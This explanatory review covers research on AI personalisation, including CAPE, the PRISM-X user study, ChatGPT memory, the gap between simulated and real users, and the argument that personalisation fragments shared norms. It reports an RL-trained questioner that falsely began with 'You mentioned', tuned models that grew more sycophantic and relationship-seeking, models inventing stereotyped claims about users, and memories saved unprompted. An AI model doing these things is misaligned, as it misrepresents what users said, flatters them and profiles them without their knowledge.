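Bose and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask good questions. They used a method called GRPO, in which the model tries several conversations about the same problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. In each conversation, the model asks its questions, a second model writes the answer, and the judge grades how well the answer suits the user.

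The model learned to ask everyone much the same questions. On AIME, a user's reply never affected what it asked next. On one medical problem, it asked eight users the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and preventing errors. Only one of the eight, an inspector, had any of these as a main preference. Another, an instrument maker, wanted symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and a pace he could control. He had no strong preference on four of the five questions the model asked him, and none of the five covered either of his main wishes.

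Bose and colleagues blame the reward, a single grade at the end that doesn't show which of the five questions helped. With 20 dimensions, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions, so the model can try only a small fraction of them. A sequence that does reasonably well on average is easier to find than a strategy that adapts to each user. CAPE learns from the same profiles but uses every preference in them as a separate example, so it doesn't have to work out which question improved the grade.

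To support this, they argue that the amount of data reinforcement learning needs grows exponentially with the number of questions. They count sequences and cite general results about learning from sparse rewards. This doesn't prove that reinforcement learning must fail here, since a model that generalises well doesn't have to try every sequence.

Other experiments do suggest that rewarding the questions themselves helps. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) trained models to clarify ambiguous requests for information from a database. One model was rewarded for asking useful questions that covered the ambiguities, and received full reward for asking nothing when a request was already clear. It asked better questions than models rewarded only for whether the final database query was correct. For preferences, Bose and colleagues propose keeping CAPE's model of the population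 fixed and rewarding a questioner after each reply for the information it gained.

But poor questions can't explain most of the gap between the two systems, because CAPE did almost as well with random ones. The larger difference is that CAPE infers preferences it never asked about, while the trained model has to ask directly about each preference it uses. A simple test would be to give the trained model's questions and the users' replies to CAPE's regression. If the score rose to nearly 80%, the missing inference would be the main problem. A fixed list of questions can also work well enough. The trained model got its best score on AIME, about two points above the population average, although it never adapted its questions there.

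Bose and colleagues found a stranger failure in a variant that conversed in ordinary language. The model began every question with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never mentioned. A real person would probably have objected, but the simulated user was cooperative and answered anyway, so nothing in the training discouraged the habit.

### Committing to the wrong type

Real people can also fail to fit any of the types a system has learned. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026) tested a version of the mixture model on replies from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. They used 2,058 profiles of real Americans as the types and had GPT-5-mini estimate how each would answer the survey's questions. The system then predicted how 17,692 other respondents had answered five of the questions, using their replies to some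 of the other 86.

Wang and colleagues compared choosing each question after the previous reply with asking everyone the same questions, chosen in advance. The table shows their results converted to the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the system gave to a person's actual answer. Each question had four possible answers, so blind guessing would give 25%.

| | After 5 replies | After 10 | After 15 | After 20 | After all 86 |
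|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions chosen after each reply | 36.1% | 36.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% | 36.9% |
| Same chosen set for everyone | 35.4% | 36.1% | 37.1% | 37.6% | 36.9% |
| Random questions | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.2% | 36.4% | 36.9% |

Adaptive questions did best at first, but by 15 replies the fixed set had overtaken them. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adaptive system settled too early on types that didn't fit the person well, then chose questions that refined this poor match. The fixed set covered a wider range. Twenty well-chosen replies also led to better predictions than all 86, since extra replies can mislead a system whose types are slightly wrong.

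On artificial respondents, whose replies came from the types, adaptive questions worked best throughout and more replies generally helped. Bose and colleagues' experiments are closer to this favourable case, because CAPE's test users came from the same source as the profiles it learned from. CAPE's limit of five questions does fall in the range where adaptive questions worked best on real people, although all the differences were small.

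Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the estimated probabilities with one expected answer per type and a small allowance for error. The system then committed to a type even faster. After a moderate number of questions, its typical probability fell below about 27%, barely better than guessing. If a system must sort people into types, it should allow for plenty of variation within each type.

### The cost of being treated as typical

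In the two-type example, 74% of the users who want formal definitions also want comprehensive coverage. If the system infers that all of them do and gives them long, thorough answers, the average score rises, but the other 26% get something they didn't want. They might have been better off with a generic answer.

CAPE's correlations may also reflect stereotypes in the language models that generated *PrefDisco*'s user profiles. For example, the profile of Lan, who is 70, includes little familiarity with algebra and a strong preference for gardening analogies and traditional methods of learning. CAPE isn't given a user's age or job, but it could still learn that people who like gardening analogies need simpler algebra. The test results would then appear to support the stereotype, because the same language models generated the simulated users.

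Comparisons with real people give some reason for concern. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) gave language models detailed information about real individuals and had them answer as those people would. Their answers were closer to those of models given only the person's demographics than to the person's own answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites 19 studies by Peng and colleagues in which the correlation between simulated and real individuals' answers averaged only about 0.2. The simulated people also varied less than real ones.

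If *PrefDisco*'s users have the same faults, they could bias CAPE's results in opposite directions. Real people would probably differ more from the average profile, so asking questions would add more than five points. Their preferences might also be less strongly correlated, so each answer would reveal less about their other preferences.

Even so, CAPE is more constrained than a language model making its own inferences about a user, because it guesses only about a fixed list of dimensions and recalculates its predictions after every reply. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented user and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the user lacked adequate support. On average, stereotypes made up 10.5% of all claims and plain inventions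 31.1%. The rate of unsupported claims varied from 27% to 59% across tasks, some of which invited guesswork. In a small pilot with two invented users, several models also kept nearly all their earlier guesses in memory as the conversations went on.

Users often can't tell when a model has guessed something about them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which studied how models infer people's demographic groups from stereotypical topics, notes that current models don't disclose whether they have made or used such an inference. There is also little evidence about how people react over time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the longer-term effects of personalised models, told its models to use what participants had stated about themselves and not to speculate further.

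Bose and colleagues recommend that systems disclose when an answer relies on inferred preferences and let users correct those preferences. They also want developers to remove identifying details from the data, obtain consent and make sure the learned correlations don't carry social biases. But CAPE's instructions to the model that writes the answer make disclosure harder, because they describe the whole profile as information "gathered from a conversation with the user", although CAPE inferred most of it. The model therefore can't identify for users which preferences they stated and which the system inferred. Listing the two kinds separately would fix this and let the model follow stated preferences closely and inferred ones more cautiously.

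Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are always equally cooperative and talkative, whereas real people give inconsistent replies and change their minds. CAPE also doesn't help users form preferences about things they have never considered. Even the simulated instrument maker gave the highest rating to preventing errors, which wasn't among the preferences in his profile. A real person asked to rate "Hands-on Verification Steps" from 1 to 5 might first need the term explained.

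## PRISM-X: what real people preferred, and how simulated users differed

Most of the results so far come from simulated users. In *PRISM-X*, an experiment from May 2026, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models without knowing which was which. One of the models had learned from ratings that each participant gave two years earlier. The experimenters then repeated the experiment with a simulated version of each participant, which allows a direct comparison between the simulations and the people they imitated. Neither study used a system to choose the questions, so *PRISM-X* tests how much personal comparison data helps, not how best to collect it.

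### From ratings to a personal model

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues gathered the original ratings from 1,500 people in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Each participant filled in a survey about their background, rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. They then held about six conversations: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the highest-rated model continued the conversation. The researchers told the models to write no more than 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings.

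The four models in *PRISM-X* all came from Llama 3.1, Meta's family of open models. The generic model was the 8-billion-parameter version as Meta released it. The pooled model was that version trained further on everyone's PRISM ratings. The personal model was trained on the same ratings but also learned something about each user. The prompted model had no further training, but its prompt described the participant. For some participants, the description listed only details such as age, gender and employment. For others, it also included their own instructions and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their 2023 conversations. Half of the prompted versions used a larger, 70-billion-parameter model.

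Both tuned models learned through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β·(g(preferred answer) − g(rejected answer))).

Here g is the logarithm of the ratio of the tuned model's probability of writing an answer to the original model's. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with g in place of the answer's value, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like the preferred ones.

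The personal model adds ten "soft tokens" to the start of each prompt. These are lists of numbers that take the place of words but don't spell anything. Learning a separate set for every user would require too much data, so the model learns ten shared sets, V1 to V10, and ten weights for each user:

user's tokens = w1·V1 + w2·V2 + ... + w10·V10.

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) describes each user by a short list of weights on shared components, as PReF does, but these components directly affect what the model writes instead of scoring its answers. Half of the training loss uses the user's own tokens and half uses a generic user's, so the model also learns what people have in common. Someone who has never rated anything gets the generic tokens.

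### Rankings, ratings and bids

The participants returned in September 2025. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that the instructions they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences. Each person completed four rounds, one for each of the three kinds of conversation in PRISM and one about emotional wellbeing. In each round they sent the same opening message to all four models and picked the best reply. They then talked to all of the models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated them from 0 to 100.

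They also bid up to $10 for a week's subscription to each model. Under the rules, a participant whose bid matched or exceeded a hidden cost price would pay only the cost price, so bidding above or below what the subscription was worth to them had no advantage. The experimenters explained only afterwards that no subscriptions were available. The average bid was $2.96.

| | Picked as best opening reply | Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | Rating, relative to generic | Weekly bid, relative to generic |
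|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.70 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both tuned models beat the generic one on every measure, even in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the training data didn't cover. But the pooled model, which doesn't represent individuals, achieved about three quarters of the personal model's gain in ratings and bids. The personal model's lead of 1.5 rating points over the pooled model was statistically significant, but its lead in the final rankings was not. In a direct comparison, participants would rank the personal model above the pooled one an estimated 51% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 53%).

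Even this small lead may not come entirely from personal data. No participant tried a model tuned to someone else, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the right weights from that of a slightly different training method.

Reply length also complicates the comparison, because people tended to pick longer replies. Opening replies averaged 355 characters for the tuned models, 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Adjusting for length reduces the personal model's rating lead over the generic model from 5.8 points to 3.3, and the pooled model's from 4.3 to 2.5. *PRISM-X* attributes the personal model's remaining lead to individual data, but the pooled model has most of that lead too. After the adjustment, the two models have identical odds in the final rankings. People's choice of opening reply still slightly favours the personal model, and this may be the fairer test,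 since people also talk longer with models they like.

Adjusting for length also removes the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings, though not in ratings, so it seems to have lost largely because its replies were short. The larger version scored about six points lower than the smaller one, and a detailed profile did no better than a few demographic facts. The experimenters had not optimised their prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with leading commercial models. The result is a reason for caution about describing users to a small open model, but it is weak evidence about how well ChatGPT uses information about a user.

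### Why personal data added so little

One likely reason is that each person supplied too little data. *Drift* (2025) reports at most 50 instances per PRISM user and considers this too few to build a reliable reward model for one person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the opening ratings of 1,396 participants. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but a median of six conversations was not enough to measure one person's tastes well. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better pooled model improved them by 1.11 points.

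The ratings are also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt twice, with scores that differed by at least 15 points and sometimes by as much as 90. These cases came from a search for inconsistent ratings only, so they don't show how common such ratings are. In *PRISM-X*, participants ranked and rated the models in the same round, but the model they ranked first matched the one they rated highest only 69% of the time.

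Another possibility is that the answers in PRISM were too similar to reveal what people disagree about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every model writes a secular reply, users' ratings can't show who wanted which. The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 recent models. On average, only 15% of a model's sets of four answers included one reflecting traditional values. Asking the model for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. Standard training methods did poorly at learning such values from PRISM's original answers and much better with the more varied sets. Active selection from a fixed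 pool of answers, such as AMPLe's, has the same limit.

The 50-word limit probably made this worse, because it leaves little room for differences in structure, depth or worked examples, the kinds of preference that *PrefDisco* and CAPE try to learn. A small model with ten soft tokens may also be unable to express subtle differences between users, although the experiment didn't vary either of these.

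Finally, people may want much the same things from a chatbot. The pooled model succeeded even though it was trained on people with conflicting wishes. However, the pool included the participants' own ratings, which may help people who return to similar topics. A model can also learn from pooled data that some kinds of request call for a different style, which personalises its answers somewhat without identifying anyone.

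*PRISM-X* can't distinguish between these explanations, but the evidence for sparse data and similar answers is strong enough that its result shouldn't be taken as proof that preferences are mostly shared. A better test would collect several hundred comparisons per person between answers written to differ. For now, a designer with only a few dozen ratings from each user will probably gain more by pooling them than by fitting a model to each person. In CAPE's experiments, too, most of the benefit came from the average profile of the simulated population.

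### What the ratings rewarded

Tuning also changed the character of the answers. GPT-5.4 graded each model's side of the conversations from 1 to 10 on four traits: sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), relationship-seeking (acting as a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences), how specific the answers were, and how readily the model took a position. The table shows how much the two tuned models differed from the other two on these traits, and how many rating points each extra point of a trait was associated with, holding length and the other traits constant.

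| | Change with tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 | +2.2 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 | +1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Taking a position | −0.11 | about 0 | about 0 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how much each trait added to the tuned models' ratings, assuming that the traits caused the higher ratings. On that assumption, being more specific to the person's situation added the most, which is a real improvement, but sycophancy and relationship-seeking together added nearly as much. Pooled data was enough to cause the change, although the personal model had the highest average on all three traits. Its average for sycophancy was only 3.1 out of 10.

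People gave these ratings within minutes of the conversation. Agreement and friendliness are pleasant straight away, while the effects of bad advice may take weeks to appear. Many of the conversations were about personal values or controversial questions, where participants could not quickly check whether the model was right. Their ratings also differed from what they had said they wanted. In the 2023 survey, they rated the importance of factuality and helpfulness at about 89 out of 100 on average, but alignment with their own values at only 54.

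Sycophancy could also build up within a conversation. When a tuned model's reply was more sycophantic, the user's next message tended to be too, and the model's following reply tended to match the user's message. Both effects were small.

Any system that learns from comparisons has this problem. Active selection doesn't solve it, because better questions help the system learn sooner which answers a user picks, including the flattering ones. AMPLe would probably put extra weight on a related dimension such as warmth. PReF could learn agreement as one of its base functions without anyone naming it. Designers could measure sycophancy separately and limit it for everyone, much as *PrefDisco* treats correctness as a requirement outside the weighted sum. They could also ask users to rate advice after trying it, although fewer people would reply. Neither *PRISM-X* nor its training data shows what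 happens when people use such models repeatedly over days.

### Being asked and being profiled

After the conversations, participants rated six ways a model could learn about them. They rated how useful each would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it. The table gives the average ratings out of 100.

| | Useful | Leaves me in control | Comfortable | Overall |
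|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions I write | 77 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| My ratings of answers | 74 | 70 | 75 | 73 |
| Full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 | 64 |
| Demographics | 64 | 58 | 60 | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 56 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| Facial expressions and eye movements | 41 | 34 | 32 | 36 |

The two methods in which users actively express a preference averaged 74, compared with 53 for the other four. People thought chat history would be nearly as useful as ratings, but expected it to give them less control. Some caution is needed because everyone in the sample had twice agreed to rate chatbot answers for money and had just spent most of an hour doing so. People who find rating answers tedious probably didn't sign up.

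The most acceptable method was also not the most successful. Some of the prompted models had received the participant's own instructions and still lost to the generic model. Chen and colleagues offer one reason why written preferences can be hard to use. Participants who said an attribute mattered to them favoured models that other people considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on simple text measures of it. More concrete requests were more informative. People whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in other conversations, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. Asking "Was that too long?" may therefore be more useful than asking someone how much they value conciseness.

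Behaviour is an unreliable substitute for asking people what they prefer. In *PRISM-X*, the favourite implied by behavioural signals, such as which model a participant wrote to most, matched the one implied by their explicit judgements only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Settings and memory in current products

Commercial chatbots use both approaches. Settings pages let users describe how they want the model to answer, and a memory feature records information from their conversations. Columbia Journalism Review notes that OpenAI's memory documentation contains the phrase "You're in control" five times. It contrasts this with a study finding that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without the user asking.

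The figure comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States. The participants used their rights under European data protection law to obtain their chat records, then donated them. The records contained 2,050 memory entries. The researchers identified entries that users had requested by searching the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "save". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request.

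This method probably overstates the share of memories that users didn't ask for. A user who writes "from now on, call me Sam" is asking for a memory without using any of the search terms. The paper's example search terms are also all in English, although 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Even so, the search would have to miss a great many requests to change the conclusion that ChatGPT created most of the entries without being asked. OpenAI's policy allows this for information that might be useful later, and users can review and delete saved memories.

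Dash and colleagues also had GPT-4o classify the entries' contents. It found personal data in 28% of them and psychological information in 52%. The psychological category includes goals and preferences as well as emotions, so an entry about wanting shorter answers could count. It also includes more intimate entries, such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. About 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive details unless the user asks. Most entries (84%) were directly based on what the user had said.

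ChatGPT's memory has since become more automatic. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes an update, called Dreaming, that replaces the list of facts with a prose profile under headings such as work and hobbies. ChatGPT writes the profile from the user's conversations and revises it in the background. OpenAI acknowledges that users can't see everything ChatGPT remembers, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*. To remove a fact, users can have to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and check the memory summary, files and connected apps for other copies, according to OpenAI's help page.

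These products therefore rely heavily on chat history, which *PRISM-X*'s participants considered useful but wanted more control over. A chatbot could give them that control by asking before it saves a preference it has inferred. For example, it could say, "You've asked for shorter answers twice. Should I always keep them short?", and the user could answer in one word.

### How the simulated participants differed

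The second half of *PRISM-X* used GPT-4o to simulate each participant from their demographic details and the instructions and self-description they had written in 2023. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations. In the other, it ranked them after holding its own conversations on the same kinds of topic. The table compares GPT-4o's rankings with the participants'. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 on average for random rankings and −1 when one reverses the other.

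| | Same favourite as the participant | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |
| Simulation, own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
| Simulation, participant's conversations | 40% | 0.22 |
| Participant's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |

The simulations fell far short of participants' agreement with themselves, shown in the last row. They did much better when averaged over everyone. Their estimates of the four models' overall popularity correlated at 0.98 or more with the real ones, though this is not a demanding test with only four models. The simulation that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the personal one, so an experiment using only that simulation would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether personal data helps.

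Position had a large effect on the simulated choices. The experimenters shuffled the models, so each position should have won about 25% of the time. Real participants ranked the first model best in 24% of rounds and the last in 29%. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the first model best in 45% of rounds and the last in 7%. Shuffling stops this bias from favouring a particular model on average, but the bias still distorts individual choices, and a personalisation system would treat them as the user's taste.

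The simulated users favoured general policy debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration to the UK, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. Conversations were much more alike among simulated users than among real people, especially about emotional wellbeing. The simulated users wrote polished messages, revealed more about themselves and repeated phrases from their profiles. Their messages averaged 2.3 on a 10-point scale of how natural they sounded, compared with 7.3 for real people's messages.

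Simulated users who readily talk about themselves make it easier to learn what they want, so a system tested on them may need better questions for real people. When users became more sycophantic, the tuned models did too if the users were real, but became slightly less sycophantic if the users were simulated. A developer who checked for escalating flattery only with simulated users could wrongly conclude that the model corrects itself.

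The problem isn't limited to GPT-4o, though a newer model might imitate people better. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback, which made AI agents look more successful than they were with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulators captured only part of the variety in how people behave when coding and writing with AI. It proposes combining simulators with complementary strengths to narrow the gap.

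*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the language model that simulated the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

Simulations are still useful for finding faults in an algorithm and detecting large differences between systems. They are much weaker evidence that a system has learned what a particular person wants, which is the aim of AMPLe and CAPE. Neither has been tested with real users, and PReF's user test was small. Such tests need not be expensive. *PRISM-X* paid its 530 participants £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total.

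## The argument that personalisation fragments shared norms, and proposals to bound it

A system that passed such tests would give each user the answers that user likes best. Some critics worry that this would leave people with less in common. They fear a fragmentation of shared norms, in which people hold fewer standards, facts and expectations in common because their models answer them differently. The argument has four steps:

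1. People increasingly use language models to find information and think problems through, so the models affect what they read and how they reason.
2. Developers tune each person's model to that person's approval.
3. People tend to approve of answers that fit what they already think, so each of them meets fewer of the facts, standards and objections that other people meet.
4. Public disagreements become harder to settle, because the two sides no longer start from the same facts or accept the same kinds of argument.

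The third step is the least certain. It requires models to learn people's opinions as well as their taste in style, and people to reward agreement. The *PRISM-X* ratings give some support for the second condition, but they also made the pooled model more sycophantic, so personalisation isn't the only cause.

Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that newspapers and broadcasters once gave a society shared news, that local editors and public intellectuals upheld its standards of acceptable speech, and that search engines and social media weakened both. Abiri expects personalised chatbots to go further, partly because a chatbot works equally well for a group of any size. Social networks with a political slant, such as Truth Social and Gab, have struggled to grow because people join a network to reach others. Abiri also built a custom version of ChatGPT to reflect the beliefs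 of Donald Trump's supporters. When asked who won the 2020 presidential election, it answered that Trump had. This shows that a user can deliberately create a partisan chatbot, but not that a chatbot would become partisan by learning from a user's choices.

Users may also find it hard to notice what they are missing. In 2021, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues used the term "epistemic fragmentation" for the isolation that targeted advertising causes. Each consumer sees only the adverts aimed at them and can't compare them with what others see. An Oxford Internet Institute profile of Milano gives the example of shoe adverts that crowd out job adverts or public health announcements. Milano and colleagues argue that warning consumers is not enough, because even sophisticated ones are vulnerable in isolation. Platforms and regulators can't easily monitor the problem either, because they don't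 know enough about each person's circumstances. Chatbots raise the same difficulty, since conversations are private and a user rarely sees how the model would have answered someone else.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, place the concern within a wider list of benefits and risks.

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For individuals | Efficiency, usefulness, autonomy, empathy and companionship | Effort of giving feedback, addiction and over-reliance, homogenisation and reinforced bias, profiling, treating the model as human, loss of privacy |
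| For society | Accessibility, representation of diverse values, wider participation, productivity | Unequal access, polarisation, malicious use, job losses, environmental harm |

The fragmentation argument connects two of these risks. When models reinforce individuals' biases, the effects add up to polarisation across society. Kirk and colleagues call this a negative externality, a harm that falls partly on people other than the user. A user's ratings won't measure this harm, because the user may be happy with the answers.

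Kirk and colleagues also describe how the reinforcement could happen. People can rate only the answers they see, so their early choices influence which answers they get to judge later. Active selection partly counteracts this by choosing questions whose replies are still uncertain, but only while the system keeps asking. Most of the evidence Kirk and colleagues cite comes from social media and recommender systems, and they describe much of their own work as informed speculation.

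### Style, beliefs and norms of conduct

Differences in style are the least worrying, because a physical therapist and a patient with back pain can read very different answers and still agree about the treatment. Style affects content a little, since a user who always gets short answers will see fewer qualifications, but people have always explained the same facts differently to different listeners.

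Differences in factual belief are more serious. People who disagree about who won an election can't debate what the winner should do. But beliefs can also diverge even when everything people hear is true. For example, one model might tell its user mainly about the costs of a new tax, while another describes the benefits.

Norms of conduct are what people expect of one another. Suppose two flatmates separately ask whether the one with the larger bedroom should pay more rent. If each model has learned that its user likes to be told they are right, both flatmates will think fairness supports their position. Neither has learned anything false, but they will find it harder to discuss the rent with each other. People can differ harmlessly on many norms, such as what to wear to a wedding or how formally to address a stranger. The differences matter most when people have to live, work or vote together.

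Most of the systems described so far are meant to learn style. Kirk and colleagues call this preference personalisation and distinguish it from value personalisation, in which the model adopts the user's ideology or moral outlook. A system meant to learn style may also learn values. One of PReF's learned dimensions could turn out to be political agreement, and even EXACT's word list includes "utilitarian", which can mean practical but can also refer to a moral theory.

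### The case against a shared average

Giving everyone the same model also spreads a particular set of norms. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that these norms come from the people who supplied the training data, who are mainly English-speaking, Western and educated. When asked what a wedding looks like, for example, models tend to describe a Western one. A few thousand annotators may set the style and values of a model that billions of people use.

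A supposedly general preference can come from very few people. Among systems from the early 2020s, five contractors supplied half the data for one of OpenAI's, and about 20 workers supplied 80% for one of Anthropic's. Kirk and colleagues describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which the companies' narrow instructions and a small workforce together determine what counts as a good answer. They call the result "implicit personalisation", because the model is already fitted to somebody, though not to the person using it.

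People with minority preferences lose most from this arrangement. Gârbacea imagines that 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, and notes that a person can be in the minority on several dimensions at once. If the majority is 60% on each of three independent dimensions, only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of people are in the majority on all three. The other 78% get something they didn't want on at least one dimension. Preferences tend to be correlated, which would change the figure, but an answer built from majority preferences can easily suit only a minority of users.

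On this view, critics compare personalisation with a neutral shared culture that a single model doesn't provide. Gârbacea argues that pushing everyone towards the majority's preferences is itself a form of manipulation, and cites evidence that heavy use of language models makes people's writing more neutral on contested questions. Abiri fears echo chambers but also worries that models trained on worldwide data could produce a single global culture and erase local ones. A society could suffer from both problems, with people losing their communities' traditions while sharing fewer facts with their neighbours.

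Gârbacea goes too far in calling personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps some people and makes nobody worse off. This is plausible if all that matters is each person's satisfaction with their own answers, but the fragmentation argument concerns harm to other people, and Gârbacea later accepts that shared reality and common knowledge may erode. The paper also describes the risks of personalisation as manageable and the harms of refusing it as certain. *PRISM-X* suggests that those harms may be small for now, since the personal model did little better than the pooled one. The case for minorities could still be strong, because a near-zero average gain can hide a large gain for a few people.

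### What Arrow's theorem adds

Gârbacea also appeals to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns voters who each rank three or more options, and it says that no rule for combining their rankings can always meet four conditions:

- The group's ranking is consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
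- No single voter dictates the result.
- The group's ranking of two options doesn't depend on how people rank a third.

Standard training fails the last condition because it ranks answers by their Borda count, or average win rate, which depends on which other answers are included. Suppose five annotators compare a direct answer with one that has some caveats. Three prefer the direct answer, so it wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. Now add a third answer made up mostly of caveats. The first three annotators rank it last, and the other two rank it above the direct answer but below the one with some caveats. The direct answer's average win rate stays at 60%, but that of the answer with some caveats rises from 40% to 70%, so it now gets the higher reward.

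| | Beats the direct answer | Beats the answer with some caveats | Beats the answer with mostly caveats | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Some caveats | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Mostly caveats | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

If the annotators compare each pair equally often, the answer with some caveats now gets the highest reward, although nobody's preference between the first two has changed. A developer who chose the third answer without much thought has decided which group the model will serve. This supports Gârbacea's claim that no way of combining people's preferences is neutral. It also complicates the 60–40 example, because pooled training doesn't always side with the majority.

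The theorem can't support much more than that. Gârbacea calls it a "conceptual motivation" and acknowledges that its formal conditions don't transfer directly, since Arrow dealt with rankings of separate options and RLHF fits continuous scores to noisy choices. In the conclusion, though, Gârbacea makes the stronger claim that the failings of pooled training come from "the impossibility of principled preference aggregation". The theorem doesn't show that a shared model serves people badly, or how badly, and many useful voting rules break one of Arrow's conditions.

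Personalisation still requires combining people's views, because any limit that applies to every user is a collective decision. A public vote on three possible rules for medical advice, for example, would be much closer to the setting of Arrow's impossibility theorem than RLHF is.

### Weights and floors

The weighted sum used by systems such as AMPLe shows why some matters need a fixed limit. Suppose an assistant scores its answers on harmlessness and helpfulness, and a user's weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Answer A is cautious, while answer B gives the user more of what they asked for but could hurt someone.

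| | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Value with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Value with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

This user gets answer B, as does anyone whose weight on harmlessness is below about 0.42. AMPLe includes harmlessness among its dimensions and would learn a weight this low the same way it learns any other.

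Designers could set a minimum weight instead. If harmlessness has a weight of at least 0.5, answer A wins. But if A's helpfulness were 0.1 instead of 0.4, its value would be 0.50 and B would win again with 0.55.

A floor prevents this. The system considers only answers that score at least 0.5 on harmlessness, then picks the one with the highest weighted sum. B scores 0.2, so no user gets it, whatever their weights and however unhelpful the alternatives. Users' weights still decide among the remaining answers, so a user who cares mostly about helpfulness may get one that scores 0.6 on harmlessness, while a more cautious user gets one that scores 0.9.

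Harmlessness floors have practical weaknesses. The harmlessness score comes from another model, which makes mistakes. If a system writes many drafts and picks the most helpful one that passes, it will tend to pick drafts whose harmlessness the scoring model has overestimated. The system also needs a fallback, such as a refusal, for when no draft passes. Someone also has to choose the floor. A floor of 0.8 would prevent more harm than one of 0.5, but it might also block answers to a nurse's legitimate question about overdoses.

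### Who sets the limits

Bounded personalisation lets users shape a model's answers only within limits that apply to everyone. Kirk and colleagues divide the limits into three tiers, and no tier can override the one above it.

| | What it covers | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier One | Responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence | National or supranational law, which the model provider must apply |
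| Tier Two | Further restrictions and requirements that reflect an organisation's values | The company that provides the model, or the one that builds an application on it |
| Tier Three | The responses a user wants to receive | The user |

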